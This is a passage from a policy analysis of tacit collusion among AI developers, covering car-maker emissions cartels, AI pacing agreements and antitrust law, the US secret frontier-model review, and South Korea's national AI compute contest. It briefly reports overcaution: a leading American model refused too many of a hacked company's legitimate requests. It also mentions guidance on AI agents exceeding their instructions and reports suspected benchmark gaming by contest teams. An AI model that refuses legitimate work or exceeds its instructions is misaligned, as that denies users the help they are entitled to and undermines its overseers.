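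The Swedish contest had the opposite result. It turned away the largest incumbent and admitted two newcomers, including Orange, the company that gave up. A government that wants to give a new AI developer a chance against established ones could reserve a place for it or give it a published bonus, as in the scoring auctions described earlier. Either method would avoid leaving the choice to a jury, but the government would still have to check that the newcomer could deliver what it promised.

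## Cartels on environmental quality, and cooperation on AI safety

The telephone companies that shared licences agreed openly on who would own a network. Firms have also agreed privately on the quality of their products, which is closer to what AI developers could do with safety. The clearest example concerns cleaning car exhaust.

### What the German car makers agreed

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which are harmful to breathe. Many diesel cars remove them by injecting a liquid called AdBlue into the exhaust. Removing more of the nitrogen oxides uses more AdBlue, so the car needs a bigger tank or the driver has to refill it more often.

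Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car needs 1 litre of AdBlue per 1,000 kilometres to meet the legal limit and 2 litres to clean its exhaust as well as it can. A 16-litre tank then lasts 16,000 kilometres at the lower dose and 8,000 at the higher one. If every manufacturer agrees on 16-litre tanks and 16,000 kilometres between refills, none of their cars can clean better than the law requires, even if the agreement doesn't mention pollution.

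In July 2021 the European Commission found that Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, which includes Audi and Porsche, had colluded in roughly this way. The companies held frequent technical meetings between June 2009 and October 2014, according to JURIST's *European Commission imposes €875 million fine on BMW, Volkswagen* (2021). The Commission found that they had agreed on tank sizes, the distance between refills and a common estimate of how much AdBlue the cars would use, and had exchanged commercially sensitive information on these points. Each company therefore knew that the others would not try to sell a cleaner car. They had the technology to do better than the law required but avoided competing on it, according to the Commission's announcement in EUbusiness' *EU fines Daimler, VW EUR 875m for colluding on emissions cleaning* (2021).

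The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million, as EFE's *EU fines BMW and Volkswagen 875 million euros for breaching antitrust rules* reported. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. The law firm Kramer Levin says this was the Commission's first decision against an anticompetitive agreement on technical development, and that the Commission cut the fines by 20%.

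The Commission also told the companies which parts of their cooperation had been lawful. They could standardise the filler neck of the AdBlue tank, discuss quality standards for the liquid and develop dosing software together, as the law firm Reed Smith (2021) explains. The Commission did not find enough evidence against their cooperation on filters for petrol cars, and it had no sign that they had coordinated on illegal devices for cheating emissions tests.

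So engineers from rival companies could lawfully design the same filler neck, but they could not agree on the size of the tank. A common tank size limits how much each company can clean its cars' exhaust, while a common filler neck lets any driver use any pump without imposing that limit.

All the companies admitted taking part, so the decision is strong evidence that firms collude on quality as well as price. It is harder to say how much cleaner the cars would otherwise have been, because nobody can observe the tanks the companies would have fitted if they had competed. The cartel lasted five years and was discovered because a member confessed. A regulator that checked only whether cars met the legal limit would have had no reason to suspect it.

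### The 1969 decree in the United States

The US Justice Department had brought a similar case in January 1969 against General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. Time reported that the federal government had encouraged car makers to develop pollution controls together, but the department accused them of using this cooperation, from as early as 1953, to delay the controls. In 1955 they had agreed to share their patents on the equipment. Sharing patents can spread a good device quickly, but it also means that no company gains much from inventing one first.

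The two sides negotiated for eight months before settling, according to the court's opinion on vLex. The companies admitted no guilt and paid no fine. The decree barred the companies from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from conspiring to present a joint position to regulators on safety and emission standards (Environmental Law Reporter, *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc*, 1982).

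The ban on a united front is especially relevant to licensing. A regulator that does not know what is feasible will ask the companies, and if they have agreed on the answer, it learns little by asking several of them. Firms under yardstick regulation must all perform badly to keep the standard low, but under licensing they could get a similar result just by agreeing to claim that nothing better is possible.

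This case is weaker evidence than the European one because it ended without a trial. In a later group of private lawsuits, the plaintiffs conceded that they were not trying to prove any specific delay, according to Hall Approved's *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution*. But the case does show that government encouragement alone does not prevent cooperation from becoming collusion.

### AI developers ask to slow down together

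AI companies have recently called for more cooperation, citing safety. In June 2026 OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules, and a day later Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that on 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading developers published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. Signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The signatories described intense competitive pressure against slowing down alone.

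On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every leading developer give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments then seek a wider international agreement. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally.

The second step requires rivals to coordinate. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's analysis, gives the example of a checkpoint at which a developer whose model can break into software at a certain rate has to obtain certain safety certifications before going further. Amodei also suggested limits on computing power, on training runs and on the use of AI to improve AI. He acknowledged that some of this might need a waiver from antitrust law, the American term for competition law. Tom's Hardware's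 *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the general aim but saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting.

On 29 September President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary and has no legal force. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor and put an independent committee of its board in charge of the system. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the Accord names no common auditor or testing method. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* (2026) reports that the signatories are to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, which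 could later become law or regulation.

These meetings could make safety work more consistent. They also bring together companies that may compete for the same approvals and that share an interest in what the government asks of them, including under its confidential framework for reviewing frontier models.

By the end of November, the companies were asking for binding rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators and would limit the speed of development. *AI leaders beg* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reported that he also proposed a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a new model to build the next one, and that Congress had still passed no new law.

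### What competition law allows

Under the Sherman Act, American courts treat some agreements between rivals, such as price fixing, bid rigging and limits on output, as illegal regardless of their benefits. They judge others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits against the harm to competition. Holland & Knight warn that a court could treat an agreement to slow AI development as a limit on output, in which case a safety justification would probably not make it legal. Developers would face less legal risk if they funded safety research together while each set its own timetable.

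One case that Holland & Knight cite involved an association of engineers that banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The association argued that cheap bids led to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence, because the Sherman Act does not let rivals decide for themselves that competition is bad for the public.

Lawyers disagree about how this applies to AI, and Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* collected several views. David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output in the end, and that the law protects them as "ancillary restraints", restrictions that a legitimate joint project needs. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thought the companies had made trouble for themselves by talking about slowing down, when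 they could have proposed joint safety protocols and let any delay follow from those.

Roger Alford, a law professor and former official in the same division, warned that developers who agreed not to adopt certain safety measures could be accused of quality-fixing, meaning an agreement not to improve their products. The German car makers are the standard example. This form of collusion matters most for a contest over safety commitments, and Lawrence's defence would not cover it, since such an agreement prevents no catastrophe.

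The uncertainty may discourage useful cooperation. A Lawfare article says a coordinated pause may be the most valuable safety measure available to the industry, but is also the form of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports that developers worry about antitrust scrutiny if they work together on safety. In December 2024, US agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. They asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by July, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. An earlier Lawfare article suggested that the agencies could use new guidance to promise to judge good-faith safety research by the rule of reason.

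The European Commission has more specific guidance, although it was not written for AI. Under its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a joint sustainability standard is unlikely to raise competition concerns if it meets several conditions. These include that any competitor can take part in developing the standard, that members stay free to adopt a higher one, and that they exchange only the sensitive information the standard requires.

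The companies' request for a broad American exemption met resistance. A Law360 headline read *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse, and David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called it a pretext for building a cartel.

Four subscribers to AI services had already sued on 18 September. They allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google illegally agreed to slow down, largely through the public statements of 12 September, according to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They do not object to a company slowing down on its own. Their allegation concerns the pace of development, not an agreement to do less safety work.

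### The same agreement in a race and in a contest

Whether an agreement on testing makes AI safer depends on what the developers would have done without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two developers are about to release rival models, and each can test for one month or three. If they test for the same time, each earns 50. If one tests for one month and the other for three, the first reaches customers sooner and earns 70, and the other earns 20. Each developer that tests for one month also raises the risk of an accident that would hurt the whole industry, at an expected cost of 15 to each of the two developers.

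A developer nets more by cutting its testing from three months to one, whatever its rival does. It nets 55 instead of 50 if the rival tests for three months, and 20 instead of 5 if the rival tests for one. Both therefore test for one month and net 20 each, although each would net 50 if both tested for three. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is how Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the developers' position. An agreement to test for three months benefits the public as well as both developers.

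Suppose the government has one licence, worth 40 to each of two developers, and gives it to whichever promises the longest testing. Each month of testing costs the winner 4, and the government can enforce the promise. Competition drives the promise up to ten months, where testing costs as much as the licence is worth. If the developers instead agree to promise three months each and let a coin toss decide, the winner nets 28, each developer's expected profit is 14, and the public loses seven months of testing.

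| | No agreement | Agreement to test for exactly three months | Agreement to test for at least three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing to reach customers | 1 month | 3 months | 3 months |
| Competing for the licence | 10 months | 3 months | 10 months |

Companies that agreed on three months to stop a race could all offer three months when they compete for a licence, even if none of them intended to mislead the government. An agreed minimum avoids this as long as the developers still compete to exceed it.

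### Telling a safety standard from a cartel

Whether a standard sets a minimum or a maximum is the most useful test, but it has limits. Developers may treat a minimum as the obvious place to stop, much as suppliers in the theory of hidden preferences stay at the reserve price. They may also write a minimum so low that it changes nothing and then persuade the government to adopt it. The Accord makes this easier by letting the signatories' own standards become law. Officials should therefore compare any proposed minimum with what the most careful developer already does.

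A minimum standard can also be too high for newcomers. Sacks objected that Amodei's proposals create fixed costs that only big developers can absorb. AI Central adds that a company that helps set a safety threshold gains influence over when a competitor's model can pass it. Some expensive tests may still be necessary, because a small company's model can also be dangerous. But if a standard drives companies out, the government will have fewer applicants for its next licence, and the remaining companies will find it easier to offer less than they could.

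Developers can share a method for testing whether a model helps to build weapons, or a warning about a newly discovered flaw, without revealing how much testing they plan to offer for a licence. The car makers went wrong by exchanging their plans. Developers should publish the standards they agree on, so that outsiders can see whether these are minimums, but keep their individual offers secret from one another. Publicity alone does not prevent collusion, since rivals can also coordinate through public announcements of their plans.

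An agreement to stop a race also needs a way to catch cheats, since in the example a developer that secretly cuts its testing to one month gains 5. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that a data centre training a new model looks much like one answering customers' questions. Outsiders therefore cannot easily check a limit on the pace of AI development, but embedded evaluators could.

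But a cartel also needs to monitor its members. If evaluators told every developer exactly how much testing the others had done, each could check that nobody was exceeding an agreed maximum. Evaluators could avoid this by giving the regulator their full findings and telling rivals only whether a developer had met the standard.

Evaluators need enough access and independence for this to work. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* found that developers were not yet giving evaluators the full access of an employee, partly to protect trade secrets. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, a hostile account, Anthropic is paying one evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. An evaluator that depends on a developer for that much money may be slow to criticise it.

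Finally, somebody without a stake in the outcome should attend the developers' meetings. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reported that in September Amodei wanted the government to permit the talks but did not think it had to take part. Permitting the talks without taking part would remove the legal risk that now discourages collusion and put no other check in its place. A competition official could attend to keep a record, and a safety expert could attend to identify when the companies are understating what is feasible. The government encouraged American car makers to cooperate in the 1950s and 1960s, but officials who only encourage cooperation may not notice when it starts to delay the work.

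## The United States review of frontier models under unpublished criteria

The United States government reviews some AI models before release, so its officials already meet with developers about new models. President Trump set up this review on 2 June 2026 through Executive Order 14409. Officials have not disclosed the criteria to the public or to much of the industry. In that respect the review resembles a beauty contest, but developers are not competing for a limited number of approvals, so the theory of tacit collusion applies only in part.

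### What the order set up

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities, with a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models meet it after consulting other officials. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) points out that no civilian regulator makes the final decision.

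The other is a voluntary framework, under which a developer can:

- ask officials whether a model it is building counts as a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early.

Early access is meant to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. A bank or a power company could use a new model to find and fix weaknesses in its software before attackers get the same model.

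The order states that nothing in these provisions authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for AI models. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created one without a statute. However, a developer cannot opt out of having its model designated. Breaking Defense (2026) notes that developers may not learn how the NSA assessed their models, because agencies share the results only "as appropriate".

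An earlier draft of the executive order allowed up to 90 days for review. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports that industry representatives argued this would slow product releases. The signed order cut the period to 30 days. (EDUCAUSE describes the draft review as voluntary, while The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* calls it mandatory.) If the lobbying worked, every developer got an easier standard without having to collude over what each would offer for a particular model.

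### Officials decide who gets access

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Five senators wrote in a letter that the directive covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, and that the company turned both models off for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time (U.S. Senate, 2026). The department relied on an export-control power that it had never used to control access to an AI model, according to the *Complaint* (2026) that the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed in a lawsuit over the secrecy of the review.

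The department and Anthropic then negotiated in private. On 26 June a limited set of trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5, and on 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models. Officials have not publicly named the partners or explained how they chose them.

OpenAI had planned an open launch of its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June. At the government's request, it instead released them to a small group of partners and told the government who the partners were. OpenAI said it did not think this kind of process should become the long-term default (RANE, 2026). On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, which followed the next day (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). Later that month, Google said it had also given the government a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, before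 releasing it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

Critics from different political camps say the review amounts to licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the order in June as "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concedes that no single step created a licensing system and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But it argues that the export controls on Anthropic implicitly threatened every other developer, so later requests were voluntary in name only.

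The administration's formal position, set out in the order, is that preclearance is not mandatory. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the power to take a model off the market comes from export-control law, and the order does not remove it. OpenAI's compliance is also weak evidence on its own, since nobody knows what would have happened if it had refused. For collusion, though, the review's legal status matters less than what developers believe, because they will treat the review as a licence if they think they need the government's consent.

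### A framework that few companies have read

On 3 August the White House said it had finished the framework on time but would not disclose its contents. The benchmark and the threshold are classified. The framework is unclassified, but an official told Axios that this did not mean the White House would "broadcast" it to everyone (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. The next day, officials went through the final version with a larger group that included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller companies. The officials did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so the companies are largely working from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

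Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) describes some of the framework's leaked contents. The framework covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks, but it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". One source told Axios that the government in effect assumes developers will know when they are making a frontier model. The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download and run. Officials from several agencies review each covered model, and the developer has to limit its own employees' access to the model during the review.

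The five senators asked on 3 August what standards officials apply, who decides, and how a company can appeal. Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. On 9 September a coalition of 28 groups, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, wrote to the president asking him to release the framework. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right.

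The best argument for secrecy, given by The Next Web, is that a published framework could reveal to attackers what officials check and what they don't. The Next Web replies that officials could publish who reviews a model, and on what timetable, without publishing the tests. Federal agencies have since issued other guidance of this kind. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that on 16 October the NSA and two civilian agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents exceed their instructions.

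Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October. A month later, the review was still voluntary. Shorouk News, relaying a Bloomberg report, said officials had discussed the tests at a White House meeting and were developing common standards with the companies that signed the White House Accord. Two members of Congress introduced a bill on 10 November that would make reviews mandatory, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

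### Approvals, queues and partner places

Officials' hidden preferences can lead to tacit collusion only if awards are rationed, developers can see rivals' offers and have time to revise their own, and they are uncertain whom officials prefer. The review does not ration awards, at least on paper. Officials can clear every model they find satisfactory, and OpenAI's broad launch came only nine days after the government lifted its controls on Anthropic.

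The review works more like a threshold approval with a hidden pass mark. The secrecy may lead a developer to prepare thoroughly or to give up, depending on how much it values approval, as with unannounced tests. The Anthropic case suggests that the leading companies value approval highly.

Reviewers' time could still become scarce. The Commerce Department's testing centre has no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Other agencies also take part in reviews, so the government can do more than this budget suggests. But if officials could review only one model at a time and spent 30 days on each, the developer reviewed first would gain a month's head start. Two developers who finished their models on the same day, and could not tell which of them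 officials preferred, might both offer little to go first.

The November bill would limit this problem. It gives the government 30 days to review a model, extendable by another 30, and lets the developer release the model if the government does not finish in time. Developers would then have less reason to compete for an early place in the queue, but they could release some models unchecked if there are too few reviewers.

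Officials could also ration approvals deliberately. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who holds back one company's model while clearing that of a competitor, perhaps one his family has invested in. If developers came to expect such favouritism, approval would become something one could win at another's expense.

Early access for trusted partners is clearly limited and awarded under secret criteria, but the applicants competing for it are mostly the developers' customers. Each developer chooses partners for its own model together with the government, so one developer's list need not shorten another's. The applicants could also hold back, for example by promising less protection for the model against theft, but only if they could see and respond to each other's promises, and they may not even know who else is being considered. Protect Democracy is concerned that officials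 might choose partners through undue influence or favouritism, which does not require collusion among applicants.

### What developers can see and revise

Leading developers publish safety frameworks, which describe the tests they run and the safeguards they will adopt if a model proves dangerous. They also publish system cards, which report test results for a particular model. Rivals can use these documents to estimate how much safety work a company does. But a system card usually appears when the model is released, too late for a rival to respond during the same review. A company also doesn't have to disclose in either document what it privately offered officials.

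The review itself gives rivals little information about each other. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the developer has to publish the results or even say that a review took place. Companies sometimes choose to disclose that they took part. In September, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its new Astra model and called the process "productive". A rival would learn from this that OpenAI took part, but not how many days of access it gave or what changes it agreed to make.

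Developers can revise their offers, since the order sets no deadline for final ones. Anthropic's talks with the Commerce Department lasted 18 days, but its revisions responded to officials' demands, and nothing suggests that it was trying to outbid anyone.

Developers may also have some idea which companies officials prefer. The Defense Department has spent much of 2026 trying to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the Center for American Progress describes "bad blood" between the company and the administration. If approvals were rationed, this would make it harder for developers to keep holding back their offers. Anthropic might offer more than the others, or decide that no offer would help.

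A different kind of restraint seems more likely here, because one developer's concession can become what officials expect from everyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer loses 1 unit of value for each day of government access it gives, and that developers normally give 10 days. A developer that gives 30 days loses 20 more units but gains goodwill worth 25, so it is 5 better off. If officials then expect 30 days for its next model without any further goodwill, it loses another 20 and ends up 15 worse off. It therefore has a reason to stay at 10 days even if it ignores its rivals. If officials also start asking the rivals for 30 days, the rivals lose too, so all the developers would benefit from agreeing that nobody will offer more than 10.

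This is close to collusion under yardstick regulation. The senators asked for consistent treatment of developers with comparable capabilities. That would be fairer, but officials without a clear standard may try to be consistent by comparing developers with each other. They could avoid this by setting the number of days in advance, based on how dangerous the model is. New models also arrive every few weeks or months, so developers who agreed to hold back could soon punish one that broke the agreement, if they found out.

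### Unequal knowledge

The secrecy does not affect all companies equally.

| | Benchmark and threshold | Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Officials in charge | Know them | Know it |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Know what officials choose to share | Commented on a draft and saw the final version |
| Other companies at the August briefing | Know what officials choose to share | Saw the final version but could not copy it |
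| Companies not invited | Know what officials choose to share | Rely on leaks and press reports |

A company that knows the review procedure can plan for the time and security measures it involves, while an outsider has to guess. Semafor reported concern in the industry that firms that weren't briefed might not submit their models, because they don't know enough about the review.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a developer would lose 200 if the government later forced its model off the market, and submitting the model for review lowers the chance of that from 20% to 5%. Submitting is then worth 30. A developer that has seen the framework knows the review will cost it 15, so it submits. A developer that hasn't seen it thinks the cost is equally likely to be 15 or 60, an average of 37.5, so it stays away. The government would then review the companies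 it already knows well and miss others that would have taken part if they had known the terms.

Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that smaller developers also worry that customers will come to prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval. Developers of open models might lose business this way even though the framework does not cover them. But being left out spares them the delay and expense of a review, which could help them catch up. Many companies with less advanced systems will probably fall outside the framework too. Not knowing the rules most hurts a company whose next closed model might reach the threshold.

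If unequal knowledge discourages newcomers, it could also make collusion easier among the few companies that remain. Officials could correct the imbalance by giving every developer the unclassified framework, even if they still kept it from the public.

### Developers' conduct so far

The known conduct of developers under the review does not show that they have colluded. The senators' letter, the coalition's letter and the Center for American Progress article all criticise how officials use their power, and none of them alleges that developers agreed to offer less safety work. (The consumer lawsuit of September over an alleged agreement to slow down concerns the pace of development.)

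Some of the evidence points to rivalry. Techdirt's *Trump's AI Framework Is So Bad* (2026) quotes a news report that executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta grew concerned that Anthropic and OpenAI would persuade the White House to adopt tighter restrictions, which could cement the two companies' lead. But competition over the rules does not prove that the companies would compete over what to offer once the rules were in place.

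Fear of the government may also lead developers to overdo some kinds of safety work. The senators suggest that American developers may be "overcorrecting" because they cannot predict what officials will object to. They cite a company that OpenAI's models hacked in July. The company had to use a Chinese model to investigate because a leading American model refused too many of its requests. Officials can easily notice refusals, so a developer that does not know the criteria may consider them a safe choice even when they prevent legitimate work.

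The clearest sign of coordination is a report in Data Privacy + Security Insider that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google "jointly submitted edits" to the draft framework. Axios wrote only that the three had given feedback. Companies often comment on draft rules together, and doing so does not mean they agreed to limit their own safety work. But joint edits could lead to the kind of united front that the 1969 decree barred the American car makers from presenting. Officials could ask each developer separately how much access and testing it can provide, and compare the answers before settling the terms of the next review.

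## Public competitions and permits for AI compute

The US review can clear every model that satisfies officials, but governments that hand out computing power have to ration it, because two developers can't train on the same chips at once. South Korea has run an unusually well-documented contest for computing power, eliminating teams in rounds since January 2026. After a dispute in August, it published every remaining team's scores.

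### How the Korean contest works

The Ministry of Science and ICT launched the project in June 2025 to develop AI models that do not depend on foreign technology. Fifteen consortia applied, and in August the ministry chose five, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and the start-up Upstage. Their models had to reach at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). The ministry planned to drop one team about every six months until two remained.

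The main prize is graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train AI models. In the second half of 2026 each remaining team receives about 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, up from 768. 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]*, reported that renting them for six months would cost about 40 billion won ($30 million) per team.

According to ZDNet Korea's *[유미's 픽] "주사위는 던져졌다"…국대 AI 첫 탈락자, 1차 발표회서 판가름?*, two of the contestants, SK Telecom and Naver Cloud, supplied some of the chips in 2025 by renting GPUs to the government, and so received none themselves. SK Telecom's chips went to Upstage and LG, and Naver Cloud's went to NC AI. A supplier that knows how many chips a rival has and when the rival got them can estimate how large a model the rival could train.

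In both rounds so far, benchmark tests counted for 40 points, expert judges for 35 and users for 25. The ministry agreed on the criteria with the teams and announced them, which makes the contest transparent by the usual standard for beauty contests. But in the first round, the ministry and the teams agreed on the criteria only in mid-December 2025, four months after the teams began work and about two weeks before they presented their models.

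### The dispute over "from scratch"

In January 2026 the ministry eliminated Naver Cloud and NC AI. Naver Cloud had scored well on performance and usability, but its model used weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. The ministry ruled that a model built "from scratch" could not use outside weights. Naver replied that it had chosen a proven component to improve the finished product.

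ZDNet Korea's *[유미's 픽] 독파모 추가 공모 나선 정부, 기업 반응은?* reported that the ministry had not clearly defined originality beforehand, though it also quoted the view that Naver should have expected trouble over using Chinese model weights in a project about national independence. In effect, originality was an unclear pass/fail requirement on top of the published scoring weights, and no number of points could make up for failing it. Naver spent months on a model that could not qualify. One industry source predicted that companies would now avoid risks until the government said what it valued most.

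The ministry then opened an extra place. ZDNet Korea's *기준 미달 시 선정 무산"…대기업 이탈 속 국대 AI 패자부활전 개막(종합)* (2026) listed six organisations that publicly declined to bid for it: Naver Cloud, NC AI, Kakao, KT, Konan Technology and the university KAIST. The two start-ups that did bid, Motif Technologies and Trillion Labs, could learn from these announcements that they had little competition. Rivals that wanted to share out contracts could use similar announcements to coordinate. However, the companies had ordinary reasons not to bid, since a newcomer would start months behind and risk a second public defeat.

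The judges could reject both bids, which protected the ministry much as a minimum offer would. Motif won. 최 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 독파모 추가선정 위원 8명 중 5명, 기존 심사에도 참여*, later reported that five of the eight judges had sat on earlier panels for the project. Using the same judges makes decisions more consistent, but earlier applicants can more easily predict the judges' preferences.

### Weights on paper and in practice

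In August Motif came last in the second round, although its model had the highest score of the four on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an international benchmark. Lee (2026) reported in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* that Motif asked for the detailed scores and an explanation. The ministry had withheld the scores to avoid harming the companies, but released them once the other teams agreed. The table uses figures from 송, *독자 AI 파운데이션 모델 2차 평가 SKT 1위…업스테이지·LG 뒤이어*.

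| | Maximum | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG AI Research | Motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 25 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 7.8 | 11.9 |
| Tests by a government agency | 15 | 13.4 | 13.3 | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| 10 outside experts | 35 | 29.3 | 29.1 | 29.5 | 27.1 |
| 49 expert users | 15 | 11.6 | 10.8 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| 185 members of the public | 10 | 7.5 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 5.7 |
| Total | 100 | 70.6 | 69.9 | 69.0 | 65.8 |

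Benchmarks had the largest weight, but the best and worst teams were only 4 points apart on them, compared with 5 points on the user evaluations. A criterion's effect on the ranking depends on how widely the applicants' scores differ as well as on its maximum score.

Which company was eliminated depended on the formula for converting index scores into points. The ministry appears to have divided each model's index score by four, so Motif's 47 became about 12 points and LG's 31 became about 8. If it had instead given the best model all 25 points and the others a proportional share, Motif would have finished with about 78.9 points and LG with 77.7, and LG would have been eliminated. A government that publishes its weights should therefore publish its conversion formulas too.

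Safety counted for very little. It was one of seven areas in the government agency's tests, alongside subjects such as mathematics and Korean. If the seven counted equally, safety was worth about 2 points in 100, and the teams' combined results across all seven differed by only 0.7 points. The experts may also have considered safety, since the ministry praised LG's model for reliability and risk management. But each team had so little to gain from better safety work that teams hardly needed to collude to avoid it.

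The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, came to the government from LG AI Research. His background is a good reason to publish the scoring in full, though it is not evidence that anyone favoured LG, which finished third.

### Could the Korean teams hold back together?

The contest meets some of the conditions for tacit collusion. Places are limited, and experts and users, whose tastes the teams can only partly predict, award 60 points. But each team submits a finished model, and rivals can't study it in time to respond in the same round.

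Suppose three teams compete for two places worth 100 each. A team can spend 20 on extra work that would put it clearly ahead of any rival that does none. If nobody does the extra work, each team has a two-thirds chance of a place and an expected gain of 66.7. If all three do it, their chances are the same, but the cost reduces the expected gain to 46.7. All three would therefore gain from holding back, but a team that secretly did the work would be sure of a place and net 80. The others could not punish it until a later contest.

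The government is preparing a much larger programme for frontier AI, which will bring more contests, and the same companies also meet as suppliers, partners and competitors in other public projects. A team that expects to need its rivals' goodwill in that programme or those projects might compete less hard now.

The teams' conduct so far looks more like rivalry than collusion. 이 (2026), in *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중*, reported in November that LG had released a new version of its model after poor benchmark results. By LG's own measurements, performance across 24 tests rose by more than 70% in eight weeks. But the model's supported languages fell from ten to two, so some of the gain may have come from concentrating on what the tests measure.

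Others suspected that teams were gaming the benchmarks. 서 (2026), in *[단독] 과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토…"벤치마크 비중 낮춰야*, reported claims that an American data company had offered teams material for raising particular benchmark scores. Artificial Analysis, which runs the index, told the ministry that it had found no sign of systematic memorisation or overfitting (fitting a model too closely to test questions). However, it sees only a model's answers, not how the developer trained the model.

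The ministry is discussing the third-round criteria with the three remaining teams, which gives them a better opportunity to coordinate. 서 quotes a source at one of the teams who wanted benchmarks to count for less. All three did worse than Motif on the index, so they share an interest in giving it less weight. Agreeing on exact weights would be harder, because only two of them can win. LG would finish third on the second-round scores. Upstage would finish third instead if the ministry cut benchmarks to 20 points and gave experts 45 and users 35. The ministry could reduce the risk of collusion by asking each team for its views separately and publishing the replies.

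In the complaints on record, Motif and members of parliament raise concerns about fairness and favouritism but do not allege that the teams agreed to hold back.

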